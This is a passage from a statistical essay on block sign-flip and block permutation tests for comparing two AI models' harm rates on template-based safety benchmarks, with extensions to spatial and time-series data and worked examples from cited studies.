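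In *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) simulated the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where researchers compare treated and untreated cells from the same animals. When animals differed only in their average level, ignoring the clusters caused no excess of false positives, though it could reduce power. When the treatment effect also varied between animals, the false-positive rate reached roughly 20% for small variation and 50% for large. An analysis that allowed for differences in average level but not in the effect had no fewer false positives. That analysis is the closest counterpart to pairing the items and then resampling them individually. For the largest clusters simulated, the design effects are about 2.3 for small variation and 8.9 for large, and the formula above gives almost the same false-positive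 rates as the simulations, 20% and 51%.

The MMLU-Pro comparisons suggest that the difference between two models varies more by subject when their scores are less correlated across questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* compares nine pairs of neighbouring models. In the four pairs whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.90, the r of the paired difference within subjects was at most 0.0004. In the four pairs with a correlation below 0.6, r ranged from 0.003 to 0.036, which produced design effects between 3.5 and 31.5 because each subject has so many questions. Nine pairs from one leaderboard are not much evidence, but the pattern makes sense. Two versions of one model will probably share most of their weak spots, so item-level resampling may understate the uncertainty in their difference only slightly. Models from different developers, with different safety training,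 seem more likely to fail on different templates.

Treating a template's effect as additive is only an approximation for yes-or-no scores. Suppose a template doubles the odds of a harmful response from both models. A harm rate of 30% rises to 46% and a rate of 5% to about 10%, so the gap between the models grows from 25 points to about 37. Subtracting one model's score from the other's therefore doesn't fully remove the template's effect. This can't create false positives when the models are equally harmful on every template, but it can make an item-level interval for a real gap too narrow.

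Averaging several responses to each item can also raise the false-positive rate of the item-level test. Response randomness is independent from item to item, so it partly hides the interaction, and averaging removes much of it. Wang found that this randomness usually contributes more noise to a paired comparison than differences between questions do, and recommends averaging to detect smaller gaps, which is good advice for precision. If all of V_e in the second case of the table is response randomness, averaging ten responses cuts it from 45 to 4.5. The r of the paired difference then rises from 0.10 to 0.53, and the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 41%. Wang's measurements leave clustering out and come from tests of correctness, so how often this happens on safety benchmarks is an open question.

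### When the error is small

Item-level methods are also adequate when blocks are small and weakly correlated. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* simulated trials with clusters in only one arm. At r = 0.01, ignoring the clusters gave an average false-positive rate of 6.1%, or 5.6% when clusters had ten members or fewer. Item-level methods are not adequate for very large blocks, even when correlation is weak, as the MMLU-Pro subjects show.

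*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals from four models, is a moderate case. It contains 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group share the same background papers and four proposals. Resampling whole groups made the intervals for the models' abilities 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. A test that ignored this much clustering would have a false-positive rate of about 8% to 12%. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples of whole groups, so the ranking did not depend on the choice of method.

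Under Abadie and colleagues' sampling rule, item-level resampling needs no correction when both models answer every item and the items were not sampled in blocks.

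## How block permutation works and when its error rate is exact

A permutation test can handle items that were sampled in blocks if it swaps the labels "A" and "B" for a whole block at a time. This is the block sign flip. For two models that answered the same items, it has four steps:

1. Add up the paired differences within each block. With yes-or-no scores, a block's total is the number of its items on which only A was harmful minus the number on which only B was.
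2. Add up the block totals. The absolute value of the sum is the test statistic.
3. Reverse the signs of some of the block totals and recompute the statistic. With K blocks there are 2^K patterns of signs, including the original one.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

The eight templates in the previous section's example have totals of 6, 5, 4, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1, which add up to 12. Reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the other six templates matter, giving 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns. The sum is at least 12 in absolute value only if the 6, the 5 and the 4 all have the same sign. The three 1s can then have any signs, because even if all three have the opposite sign, the absolute value is still 15 − 3 = 12. That makes 2 × 8 = 16 patterns, so p = 16/64 = 0.25.

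The item-level test gave 0.0075 on the same data. The larger value is easier to believe, because nearly all the evidence against model A comes from three templates, and three random signs all agree one time in four. The variance of the sum across the sign patterns is 36 + 25 + 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 80, the same as in the previous section, where the products within templates were added. The two match because flipping whole blocks includes those products automatically.

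*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used this test on a capability benchmark of 136 tasks in which AI agents set up running software systems. The tasks belong to 14 families of related scenarios, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 sign patterns. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 102 tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 72. The p-value for that gap was 0.0015, which corresponds to about 25 of the 16,384 patterns. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 tasks, and its gap to Gemini 3.6 Flash had a p-value of 0.59.

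### The proof

Write X for the data, T(X) for the statistic, and gX for the data after a rearrangement g. Suppose there are M allowed rearrangements. The guarantee needs two conditions:

- The rearrangements form a group. Leaving the data alone is one of them, another member of the set can undo each one, and doing two in a row has the same effect as some single member. Sign flips qualify. For example, flipping template 1 and then flipping templates 1 and 2 is the same as flipping template 2.
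- If the null hypothesis is true, gX has the same joint distribution as X for every allowed g. This is exchangeability, in the broad sense that covers sign flips as well as shuffles. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, call it the randomization hypothesis.

The proof, which they credit to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952, is short:

1. Rearranging the data and then listing all M rearrangements of the result gives the same list as before, in a different order. This follows from the group property. So the M values of the statistic are the same whichever arrangement an analyst happens to start from, and only the one labelled "observed" changes.
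2. The p-value of an arrangement is its rank in that list, counted from the largest statistic down and divided by M. At most a share α of the arrangements can therefore have a p-value of α or less.
3. Under the null hypothesis, X and hX have the same distribution for any allowed h, so the probability that p is at most α is the same for both. Averaging over all M choices of h gives

P(p ≤ α) = expected share of arrangements with p ≤ α ≤ α.

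Given the list, each of its M arrangements was equally likely to have occurred, so the rank of the observed statistic is uniform apart from ties. The false-positive rate is exactly α if there are no ties and αM is a whole number, and at most α otherwise.

Both conditions are necessary. Item-level sign flips form a group, but they violate the second condition when differences within a template are correlated. Some researchers have violated the first condition by using "balanced" permutations, which swap exactly half of each group with the other group. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) discusses these permutations. They aren't a group, and tests based on them produce too many false positives, even though the comparison looks especially fair. Flipping exactly half of the templates each time would also violate the first condition, because two such flips in a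 row can leave any even number of templates flipped.

The proof doesn't use r, a variance or a normal distribution. Swapping a template's label flips the sign of every paired difference in it, so the product of any two, D_i and D_j, stays the same. Every rearranged dataset therefore keeps the dependence in the real one, and r can be 0.01 in one template and 0.9 in the next. The analyst needs to know which items belong together, but not how strongly they are correlated. This is a big advantage for a benchmark with few templates, where any estimate of r would be poor.

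In one simulation setting in *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), with ten clusters and a shared error in each, an ordinary regression test had a false positive rate of 49%. A common correction for unequal variances reduced the rate to 10%, and flipping signs by cluster reduced it to 5.3%.

### Few blocks and ties

Flipping every block's sign leaves the absolute sum unchanged, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with K blocks is 2/2^K. With five blocks, the minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level, even if each block contains thousands of items and all five blocks favour the same model. Six blocks can reach 0.031, but only if all six favour the same model. Significance at the 1% level requires at least eight blocks.

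K counts only the blocks with a non-zero total, so an analyst who plans for six templates may end up with K = 4. A one-sided test can reach a p-value of 0.031 with five blocks, but only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the scores.

Testing several pairs of models raises the minimum number of blocks further. Seven models, as in *FDE-Bench*, make 21 pairs. Dividing 5% by 21 gives a threshold of 0.0024 per pair, which requires at least ten blocks. With 14 families, the 30-task gap between the two Gemini models is still significant at this threshold.

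Ties make the test conservative. In the eight-template example, all six non-zero templates agree in 2 of the 64 patterns, so the largest sum, 18, has a p-value of 2/64 = 0.031. The next largest sum, 16, occurs in the six patterns where one of the 1s points the other way, so its p-value is (2 + 6)/64 = 0.125. No p-value lies between these, so a "5%" test on these totals has a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Hoeffding's original version always reports a difference at a sum of 18 and does so at random, with probability 0.2, at a sum of 16, which raises the rate to (2 + 6 × 0.2)/64 = 5%. Few analysts would want a safety finding to depend on a random number, and Hemerik and Goeman note that such a test is harder to reproduce.

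### Drawing patterns at random

Fifty templates have about 10¹⁵ sign patterns, so analysts draw a random sample of them instead. The guarantee survives if the observed arrangement counts as one of the draws:

p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme) / (1 + number of draws).

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how narrow training can make a language model misbehave broadly. It uses this formula with 10,000 random sign patterns on per-cluster differences, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

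Without the 1s, a test can give p = 0, and it will do so too often. With 100 draws and no ties, the observed statistic exceeds every draw in about one of 101 tests even when the models don't differ. That is roughly four times the rate allowed by the threshold of 0.0024 for 21 pairs.

The block sign flip doesn't require special software. An analyst can use an item-level sign-flip test and enter each model's count of harmful responses per template instead of its score per item. The test in the evalci library, for instance, goes through every sign pattern when there are 12 items or fewer, according to Chandrahas. If the blocks differ in size, entering counts keeps the comparison about the overall gap between the models, while averages would give a small template the same weight as a large one.

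### Matching the shuffle to the question

Besides swapping model labels, benchmark analysts can shuffle an attribute of the items to test whether it affects the scores. Which shuffles are valid depends on how the attribute is distributed over the blocks. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) sets out the main options for brain imaging, where a block is often several scans of one person.

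| Question | Rearrangement | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models differ on the same items? | Swap the model labels for all items of a block at once | 2^K |
| Does an attribute that varies within blocks matter? | Shuffle the attribute among the items of each block | the product of the numbers for each block |
| Does an attribute that is fixed within blocks matter? | Shuffle the attribute among whole blocks of like size and structure | at most K! |
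| What is one model's harm rate? | None | – |

**Attributes that vary within a block.** To test whether the social group named in an item of the bias test BBQ affects the answers, an analyst shuffles the group labels only within each template. Blocks can differ in size and in r. Even two templates of ten items each, with five items for each of two groups, allow 252 × 252 = 63,504 rearrangements.

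BBQ's templates also vary the context and the question, so labels should move only between items that match on both. Blocks can also contain smaller blocks. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) represents such data as a tree and marks each branching point as open or closed to shuffling. Branches can change places only if they have the same size and internal structure.

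However, the large number of rearrangements can be misleading. Shuffling within templates tests the hypothesis that the group named makes no difference in any template. If the group matters in only some templates, the test can be significant with just two templates, which provide little evidence about new ones. For a claim about new templates, the analyst can calculate the difference between the two groups in each template and flip the signs of those differences. This allows the effect to vary between templates, but it again requires at least six blocks.

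Shuffling within blocks can't test an attribute that is the same for every item in a block. Suppose each template is a block, two people wrote the templates, and the question is whether one writer's requests get more harmful responses. Every item from a template has the same author, so shuffling author labels within templates changes nothing and always gives p = 1. The test has to shuffle the labels between whole templates instead. If each person wrote three templates, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four templates each, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 0.029.

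In Winkler and colleagues' 2014 framework, whole blocks can change places only if they are the same size and their items are in a consistent order. Otherwise the rearranged data would have a dependence structure that the real data could not have. If some templates in a benchmark have 5 items and others have 30, an analyst would have to shuffle the two groups separately.

If model A is harmful on 60 of 500 requests, its harm rate has no second model label to swap, and swapping harmful and harmless responses would change the rate from 12% to 88%. *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples* (Dutz and Zhang, 2025) shows that for a yes-or-no outcome, the only rate with a usable symmetry is one half. An exact test of this kind could check whether a model is harmful half the time, but not whether it is harmful 12% of the time. It also can't put an error bar on the 12%.

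In *FDE-Bench*, Ding and colleagues flip signs by family when they compare models, but their interval for Gemini 3.6 Flash alone, 67.1% to 81.5%, comes from a formula that assumes the 136 tasks are independent, so it doesn't account for dependence within families.

### The cost of shuffling at the wrong level

*Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (Manage, Accorsi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the wrong shuffle produces a false positive. PERMANOVA is a permutation test that biologists use to see whether groups of samples differ in overall make-up, such as the mix of gut bacteria. Manage and colleagues took 250 stool samples from a study that had sampled the same people repeatedly. They kept the real bacterial profiles and invented attributes with no true effect, repeating this 500 times. Some attributes were fixed for each person, as sex is.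 Others could change between a person's samples, as diet does, but were more common in some people than in others. They also ran the analysis on 208 nasal samples from mothers and infants.

| Samples | Attribute | False positives, free shuffling | False positives, matching shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut | fixed within person | 73.8% | 5.4% |
| Gut | varies within person | 30.4% | 4.2% |
| Nose | fixed within person | 21.4% | 4.0% |
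| Nose | varies within person | 97.8% | 5.2% |

The matching shuffle moves whole people in the "fixed" rows and samples within a person in the "varies" rows. With 500 repetitions, all four of its rates are consistent with 5%. Free shuffling fails in every row, and its error isn't consistently larger for either kind of attribute, so an analyst can't assume that the error will be small for one of them.

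Adding the person to the statistical model as an extra variable while still shuffling freely was not a reliable substitute. For attributes that varied within a person, entering the person before the attribute gave 4.2% false positives on the gut samples but 34.6% on the nasal samples. Entering the person after the attribute gave close to 100% on both.

The study also avoids the equal-size rule by permuting the attribute and leaving the scores in place. Its proof of exactness therefore lets people with different numbers of samples exchange labels, provided the attribute is exchangeable between people regardless of how many samples each has. This was true by construction in the simulations, which assigned the attribute at random. It is less plausible for benchmark writers, since one who fills each template 30 times may also write a different sort of template from one who fills each five times.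 Shuffling only among blocks of similar size is safer in that case.

For AI models, the blocks can be model families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether several interpretability metrics are associated with the transfer scores of 21 models. For one metric, the correlation was 0.84, and shuffling the scores freely gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only within model families gave p = 0.405. Another metric, with a correlation of 0.90, stayed significant under the within-family shuffle (p = 0.014). The first metric's very small p-value came largely from differences between families, of which there were few. Its association could still be real, because the within-family shuffle tests only for an association inside families, and 21 models leave little data for that.

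### When free shuffling happens to work

The simulations in *Multi-level block permutation* show when the restriction is needed and how much it reduces power, the share of real effects that the test detects. One design has 36 observations in nine blocks of four, with each block modelled on four siblings, two of them identical twins. Winkler and colleagues varied the dependence within blocks separately for the errors (the part of the scores that the attribute doesn't explain) and for the regressor (the attribute being tested). "Strong" in the table means a correlation of 0.8 between identical twins and 0.4 between other siblings.

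| Dependence in errors | Dependence in regressor | False positives, free | False positives, restricted | Power, free | Power, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 5.0% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 47.6% |
| none | strong | 5.1% | 5.1% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| strong | none | 4.9% | 4.9% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| strong | strong | 10.4% | 5.0% | not valid | 34.3% |

Free shuffling failed only when both the errors and the regressor were dependent. If the attribute is spread over the blocks at random, an unusually harmful template raises scores on both sides of the comparison, so free shuffling still works. If the attribute also clusters, a difference between templates can be mistaken for an effect of the attribute.

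This exception doesn't apply when comparing two models. That comparison tests the average paired difference, which is the coefficient of a constant in a regression. A constant has the same value on every item in a block, so it is as dependent within a block as a regressor can be. Correlation between paired differences is therefore enough to make item-level flips invalid, as shown in the previous section.

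Where both methods were valid, the restriction lowered power by one to two percentage points, for example from 46.5% to 44.3%. This small loss is worth accepting because the analyst doesn't have to know whether the dependence matters. The drop to 34.3% in the last row is mostly due to strong dependence lowering the effective sample size, rather than to the method.

Restricting the shuffles can reduce power more in smaller designs. With 15 independent observations in five blocks of three, moving only whole blocks reduced power from 45% to 38%, and shuffling only within blocks reduced it from 48% to 35%. Allowing both kinds of move kept it at 47%. So an analyst shouldn't rule out a shuffle that would be valid for the data.

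Winkler and colleagues also applied both methods to brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, which recruited many twins and siblings. With free shuffling, they found four small regions where the thickness or area of the cortex seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index. None was significant when the shuffling preserved family structure. They found no earlier study that reported those regions, so the findings were probably false positives.

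### Symmetry and equal means

The guarantee for the block sign flip holds under the null hypothesis that swapping the models' labels on any set of templates leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Under this null hypothesis, model A can still be much worse than model B on one template, as long as the author was equally likely to write a template on which B is worse in the same way.

By "equally harmful", people usually mean that the two models' harm rates are equal on average, which is a weaker condition than full symmetry. Suppose every template has ten items. On one template in ten, model A alone responds harmfully to nine items. On each of the others, model B alone responds harmfully to one. The averages are equal, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. But a benchmark of ten randomly drawn templates has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none on which A fails badly. All ten totals are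 then −1, the p-value is 2/1,024 = 0.002, and the test finds A significantly safer. As a test of equal averages, its false-positive rate is therefore 35%. With 50 templates, it is still about 11%.

The error also goes in a dangerous direction, since the model that looks safer is the one with rare but severe failures.

A different permutation test would not solve this. Dutz and Zhang prove that when a difference can take more than four values, no randomization test is exact for the hypothesis that its mean is zero. This result does not apply to single items with yes-or-no scores, because their paired difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the mean is zero, −1 and 1 are equally likely, so the distribution is symmetric. The sign-flip test is therefore an exact test of equal harm rates when items are independent. But the total for a template with two items can take five values, from −2 to 2, so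 moving from items to blocks handles the dependence but loses the exact guarantee about averages.

Randomized experiments have the same limitation. According to *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024), permuting treatment labels gives an exact test of whether the treatment leaves the whole distribution of outcomes unchanged, but not of whether its average effect is zero.

The distinction matters less with many blocks. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that randomization tests are often approximately valid for the weaker hypothesis in large samples, and in the example above the false-positive rate falls towards 5% as the number of templates grows. *On the implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (2021) describes a version for few clusters that flips the sign of one estimate per cluster, which is also only approximate. With few templates, a significant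 result from a block sign-flip test is good evidence that the two models fail in different ways. To conclude that one is more harmful on average, an analyst also has to argue that the block totals would be roughly symmetric if the averages were equal.

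## Block permutation for data spread over space or time

The block sign flip is valid only if block totals are symmetric and the totals of different blocks are unrelated. Templates written separately usually meet the second condition. Items with a place or a time, such as satellite image tiles or scenes along a driving route, often don't, because their dependence fades gradually with distance. Such data have no natural block boundaries, so the analyst has to choose where to cut, and items on either side of a cut are still related.

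### What crosses the cuts

Spatial statisticians call the distance beyond which two observations are uncorrelated the range. Young (2026) proved in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* that an image of n by n pixels with a range of r pixels has an effective sample size on the order of n²/r². The million pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 image with a range of 20 pixels are therefore equivalent to 2,500 independent ones, up to a constant factor.

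If blocks are much longer than the range, most of the dependence falls inside them. The remainder can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose an evaluator compares two driving models on 600 consecutive scenes, and the paired differences of scenes k steps apart have a correlation of φ^k. With φ = 0.6, this is below 0.01 by the tenth scene. If each difference has a variance of 1, adding the covariances of all pairs gives the variance of the sum of b consecutive differences:

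S(b) = b(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φ^b)/(1 − φ)².

The sum over the whole route has variance S(600). A sign flip with K = 600/b blocks keeps the covariances within each block but loses those between blocks, so the variance of the flipped sums is K × S(b) on average. The ratio S(600) / (K × S(b)) is the design effect that remains after blocking, and the formula used earlier for item-level tests converts it into a false-positive rate.

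| Scenes per block | Blocks | Correlation of neighbouring totals | Remaining design effect | False-positive rate of a "5%" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.60 | 3.99 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.24 | 1.52 | 11% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 6.2% |
| 50 | 12 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 5.4% |

The first row is the item-level test. Blocks of 20 scenes remove most of the error. Blocks of 50 improve the rate by less than another percentage point and leave only 12 blocks, so the normal approximation behind the last rate is rough.

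Cuts between blocks matter more in two dimensions because blocks have more neighbours. A row of 16 blocks contains 15 neighbouring pairs, but a four-by-four square contains 24 pairs that share a side. If the totals of neighbouring blocks have a correlation of 0.1 and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the false-positive rate is about 7.2% for the row and 8.6% for the square.

### Rotating blocks to test for isotropy

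*A robust nonparametric test for spatial isotropy in lattice data* (Gierse and Fried, 2026) comes closest to a direct trial of block permutation on spatial data. Its null hypothesis is isotropy, which means that the dependence between two locations varies only with distance, not direction. Wind can break isotropy, for example by carrying pollen further along one axis of a field than the other.

The test uses the variogram, which gives the variance of the difference between the values at two locations as a function of the distance and direction between them. Under isotropy, cells one step apart horizontally should differ as much, on average, as cells one step apart vertically. The test statistic measures how much the variogram estimates differ between such pairs of directions.

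To judge how much disagreement chance would produce, an older test by Guan, Sherman and Calvin uses subsampling. It slides a small window over the grid, recalculates the statistic in every window, and compares the full-grid value with the results. Gierse and Fried replaced this with block permutation:

1. Cut the grid into non-overlapping square blocks.
2. For each block, decide at random whether to rotate it by 90 degrees or leave it alone.
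3. Estimate the variogram again, using only differences between cells in the same block. Rotation gives the cells at a block's edge new neighbours, so differences across the cuts would be meaningless.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the observed statistic with those of the rearranged grids.

They simulated 1,000 normally distributed random fields for each setting on a 24-by-24 grid. Block permutation used 16 blocks of six by six cells and 1,000 random rearrangements, while subsampling used overlapping windows of five by five cells. They estimated the variogram in three ways. Matheron's estimator is the classical average of squared differences, Genton's resists isolated outliers, and their own, MCD.diff, resists patches of outliers. The table gives the share of isotropic fields in which a 5% test wrongly rejected isotropy when the range was eight cells, the longest simulated.

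| Estimator | Pairs of directions compared | Subsampling | Block permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheron | 1 | 7% | 6% |
| Matheron | 2 | 8% | 5% |
| Matheron | 4 | 11% | 6% |
| Genton | 1 | 7% | 6% |
| Genton | 2 | 12% | 5% |
| Genton | 4 | 24% | 4% |
| MCD.diff | 1 | 17% | 4% |
| MCD.diff | 2 | 27% | 5% |
| MCD.diff | 4 | 47% | 1% |

With 1,000 fields, the standard error of a 5% rate is 0.7 percentage points, so the 6% results are consistent with an accurate test. Subsampling was least accurate with the robust estimators and many directions. With Matheron's estimator its error was modest, and at a range of two cells the error was close to zero (rates of 5% to 7%).

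With the classical estimator, block permutation had about as much power as subsampling. When dependence reached √2 times as far along one axis as along the other, again with a range of eight, block permutation detected the difference in 90%, 79% and 68% of fields for one, two and four pairs of directions. Subsampling detected it in 92%, 81% and 66%.

Block permutation lost power with MCD.diff and four pairs of directions, the configuration with the 1% false-positive rate in the table. It detected the same stretch in 14% of fields, compared with 83% for subsampling. Subsampling's figure is inflated, though, because the test also rejected 47% of isotropic fields. After Gierse and Fried adjusted both tests to a true 5% false-positive rate, block permutation detected the stretch in 46% of fields and subsampling in 30%. When the stretch ran diagonally, however, subsampling often had the higher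 adjusted power, for instance 63% against 52% with Matheron's estimator and two pairs of directions.

Block permutation was also slower than subsampling. On the small grid, it took 21 to 73 seconds, while subsampling took 1.4 to 4 seconds. On a 40 by 40 grid, block permutation was about three to nine times slower and took up to 265 seconds.

Block permutation can produce many false positives when outliers break the symmetry behind the test. Gierse and Fried placed an elongated patch of outliers on isotropic fields, like one a long cloud might cause in a satellite image. The patch affects more differences in one direction than in the other, so a rotated block no longer resembles an unrotated one. With Genton's estimator, the false-positive rate was around 50%. MCD.diff largely ignores such a patch and kept the rate near 5% when comparing one or two pairs of directions.

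They also applied the tests to a satellite image of Amazon forest, 60 by 60 pixels and partly covered by cloud. Block permutation rejected isotropy in eight of nine configurations. The ninth, with p = 0.11, was the one that had lost power in the simulations. Splitting the image into quarters gave such varied results that they questioned whether the forest had the same dependence structure throughout, which all these tests assume.

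### How far the likeness to swapping labels goes

Rotating a block is much like swapping two models' labels in it. With Matheron's estimator and one pair of directions, each block contributes one number, its horizontal estimate minus its vertical one, and a 90-degree rotation reverses that number's sign. A second rotation leaves the block upside down, which doesn't change any squared difference from the original, so it restores the sign just as a second label swap would. In this case, the isotropy test is a block sign-flip test on 16 numbers.

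Neither move is exactly valid when neighbouring blocks are related. If the image is isotropic, rotating all of it leaves its joint distribution unchanged, but rotating one block changes how its cells line up with the cells in neighbouring blocks. Gierse and Fried support their test with simulations, which give good results even at a range of eight cells, longer than the six-cell side of a block.

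This is probably because their statistic uses only differences between cells a step or two apart. Slow variation that neighbouring blocks share mostly cancels when one cell is subtracted from the next. A comparison of two models instead adds up paired differences, so the shared variation stays in the totals. If model A fails on cloudy tiles and one bank of cloud covers three blocks, all three totals shift towards model B. We therefore can't assume that a model comparison on blocks of the same size would have the low false-positive rates found in the isotropy study.

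The study also provides little evidence on whether to move blocks or items, because it compared block rotation with subsampling. The test has no item-level version, since a single cell looks the same after rotation. The simulations show that, for this null hypothesis and these fields, rotating blocks controls false positives better than subsampling with a small sliding window. The test's validity and its use of rotation both depend on the symmetry of isotropy. That reasoning doesn't carry over to comparing two models' harm rates, because the rates can be equal whether or not failures are spread evenly in every direction, and rotating the tiles in a block would leave both models' harm counts unchanged.

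### Correcting the statistic instead of the shuffle

Work on time series offers a way to use permutations without any blocks. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, shuffle single observations and repair the test by changing the statistic. In *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024), they extend this to regression and to tests for a trend. The argument for a trend test has three steps:

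1. After shuffling, a long series behaves like independent draws with variance σ². The spread of the shuffled slopes therefore reflects σ² alone.
2. In the real order, the spread of the slope depends on τ², which is σ² plus twice the sum of the covariances between observations one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If τ² is larger than σ², comparing the real slope with the shuffled ones gives too many false positives.
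3. Dividing each slope by a standard error that includes the estimated covariances removes the mismatch. The estimate approaches τ in the real order and σ in a shuffled one, so both ratios approach a standard normal distribution.

The corrected test is approximately valid in large samples if the series behaves the same way throughout, its dependence fades fast enough, and extreme values aren't too common. It is still exact if the observations are exchangeable.

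For a series with a correlation of 0.6 between successive observations, τ² is four times σ². A one-sided 5% test without the correction should then have a false-positive rate of 1 − Φ(1.645/2), or about 21%. In simulations by Romano and Tirlea, the rate was between 18% and 22% for series of 20 to 1,000 observations, so a longer series didn't help. With the correction, it was between 1% and 5%. The corrected test can still reject too often in short series when the correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.6, it rejected 19% of the time with 20 observations and 14% with 100, and the rate settled near 5% in longer series.

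The earlier paper tests whether successive observations are uncorrelated, which is weaker than being independent. In one of its examples, each value is a product of several random numbers, some of which it shares with its neighbours, so successive values are uncorrelated but tend to be large or small in magnitude together. With 1,000 observations and the strongest dependence simulated, plain shuffling wrongly rejected the hypothesis of no correlation 34% of the time, and the corrected test did so 6% of the time. Romano and Tirlea also prove that plain shuffling can reject almost always in extreme cases. It would then report a positive correlation nearly half of the time when the true one is slightly negative.

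Heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values, slow the corrected test's approach to a 5% false-positive rate. In a heavy-tailed regression example, its rate was 26% with 1,000 observations and 11% with 10,000, while the classical test's rate was 98% at both sizes. In a strongly dependent example with normal tails, the corrected test's rate was between 4% and 9% in nine of ten settings. The later paper suggests checking how heavy the tails are by computing the kurtosis of the products that enter the standard error. Paired differences on a rare harm have high kurtosis. If two equally harmful models disagree on 1% of items, the kurtosis of the difference is 100, compared with 3 for a normal variable.

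A benchmark analyst could use this test to see whether a model's failures become more common over a long drive. The test can't compare two models' average scores, because shuffling the items leaves the sum of their scores unchanged. To compare them, an analyst could divide the sum of paired differences by a standard error that allows for dependence, and then flip signs. The same reasoning suggests this would work in large samples, but these two papers prove it only for shuffles of order.

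### Shuffling the order of blocks

A third approach cuts a series into short consecutive blocks and shuffles their order, leaving each block intact. Kang and Seo (2026), in *DOMIC*, use it to detect a change in how two series, such as share prices and bond yields, depend on each other. They use blocks of equal length and shuffle both series in the same order.

Their proof of exactness follows the general one from the previous section and requires the blocks to be exchangeable. They say that short-range dependence "does not by itself make adjacent blocks exchangeable", and they give no bound on the resulting error. Exchangeability can fail because the last observation in one block resembles the first in the next, and shuffling the blocks breaks this link. The real order can therefore look unusual among its rearrangements even when nothing has changed. Seasons cause a separate problem, because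 a winter block and a summer block can have different distributions however weak the dependence between them.

The error can be small. On simulated series with a correlation of 0.6 between successive observations, shuffling single time points gave false positives 24.5% of the time. Shuffling blocks of 20 or 50 brought the rate to within one standard error of 5%. But the test then had little power. For one kind of change, it rejected the null hypothesis in 7.0% of series, no more often than when there was no change. For a stronger version of that change, it did so in about 20%. Kang and Seo think the likely cause is the low effective sample size, which is 150 for the mean of 600 such observations.

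Exactness also requires a block length fixed in advance. Kang and Seo's own procedure instead chooses the length by estimating from the data how quickly dependence fades, and they point out that neither of their exactness results covers this procedure. Its false-positive rates were 4.3% to 5.5% in three simulated designs but 9.0% in a fourth, where fixed lengths of 20 and 50 both gave 6.5%. The 9.0% has a standard error of two percentage points, so it is only weak evidence of a real problem. Trying several block lengths and reporting the one with the smallest p-value would inflate the false-positive rate much more.

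Kang and Seo also describe a permutation test for whether blocks are exchangeable. If they are, the correlation between neighbouring block means should be no more extreme in the real order than in shuffled orders. The test is exact even with few blocks. A significant result indicates that the blocks are too short or that conditions drift, but a non-significant result doesn't prove exchangeability, especially with only a dozen blocks.

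### Test items with coordinates

Tests of models that read maps or drive cars use data with physical coordinates. Most prompts in safety benchmarks have no physical location, and distances between their texts raise separate problems. *Verifiably grounded machine interpretation of lunar geology* (2026) evaluates a vision-language model that writes geological descriptions of map tiles of the Moon. Each tile is 512 pixels wide, about 51 kilometres at the equator, and the next one starts 128 pixels further on. Neighbouring tiles therefore share three-quarters of their area, and a tile far from any boundary overlaps 48 others.

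The study divides the map into large "macro-blocks" and assigns each one to training, validation or testing, so that no test tile shares pixels with a training tile. Its 500 scored tiles fall into 34 macro-blocks, about 15 in each. It calculates error bars by resampling whole macro-blocks, which gives materially wider intervals than resampling individual tiles.

The same macro-blocks would suit a block sign flip between two versions of the model. With 34 of them, there are about 17 billion sign patterns, which is plenty. The study's fixed scrambling rule also helps, because it scatters the macro-blocks over the map, and the test set has only about 9% of the tiles. If the scatter is effectively random, roughly two-thirds of the test macro-blocks have no other test block on any of their four sides. The training areas in between act as gaps, and an analyst could merge the test blocks that do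 touch. Young's result supports gaps of this kind, with blocks separated by a distance proportional to the range.

However, block length should depend on the distance over which scores are correlated, which can be longer than the overlap between tiles. When the lunar model dated the surface from the images alone, it defaulted to ages typical of lunar lava plains in general. Its errors could then be similar across a whole plain, and a large plain may cover several macro-blocks. An analyst couldn't see this from the map alone, but could estimate the distance from other models' scores on the same tiles. This would keep the choice of block length separate from the comparison being tested.

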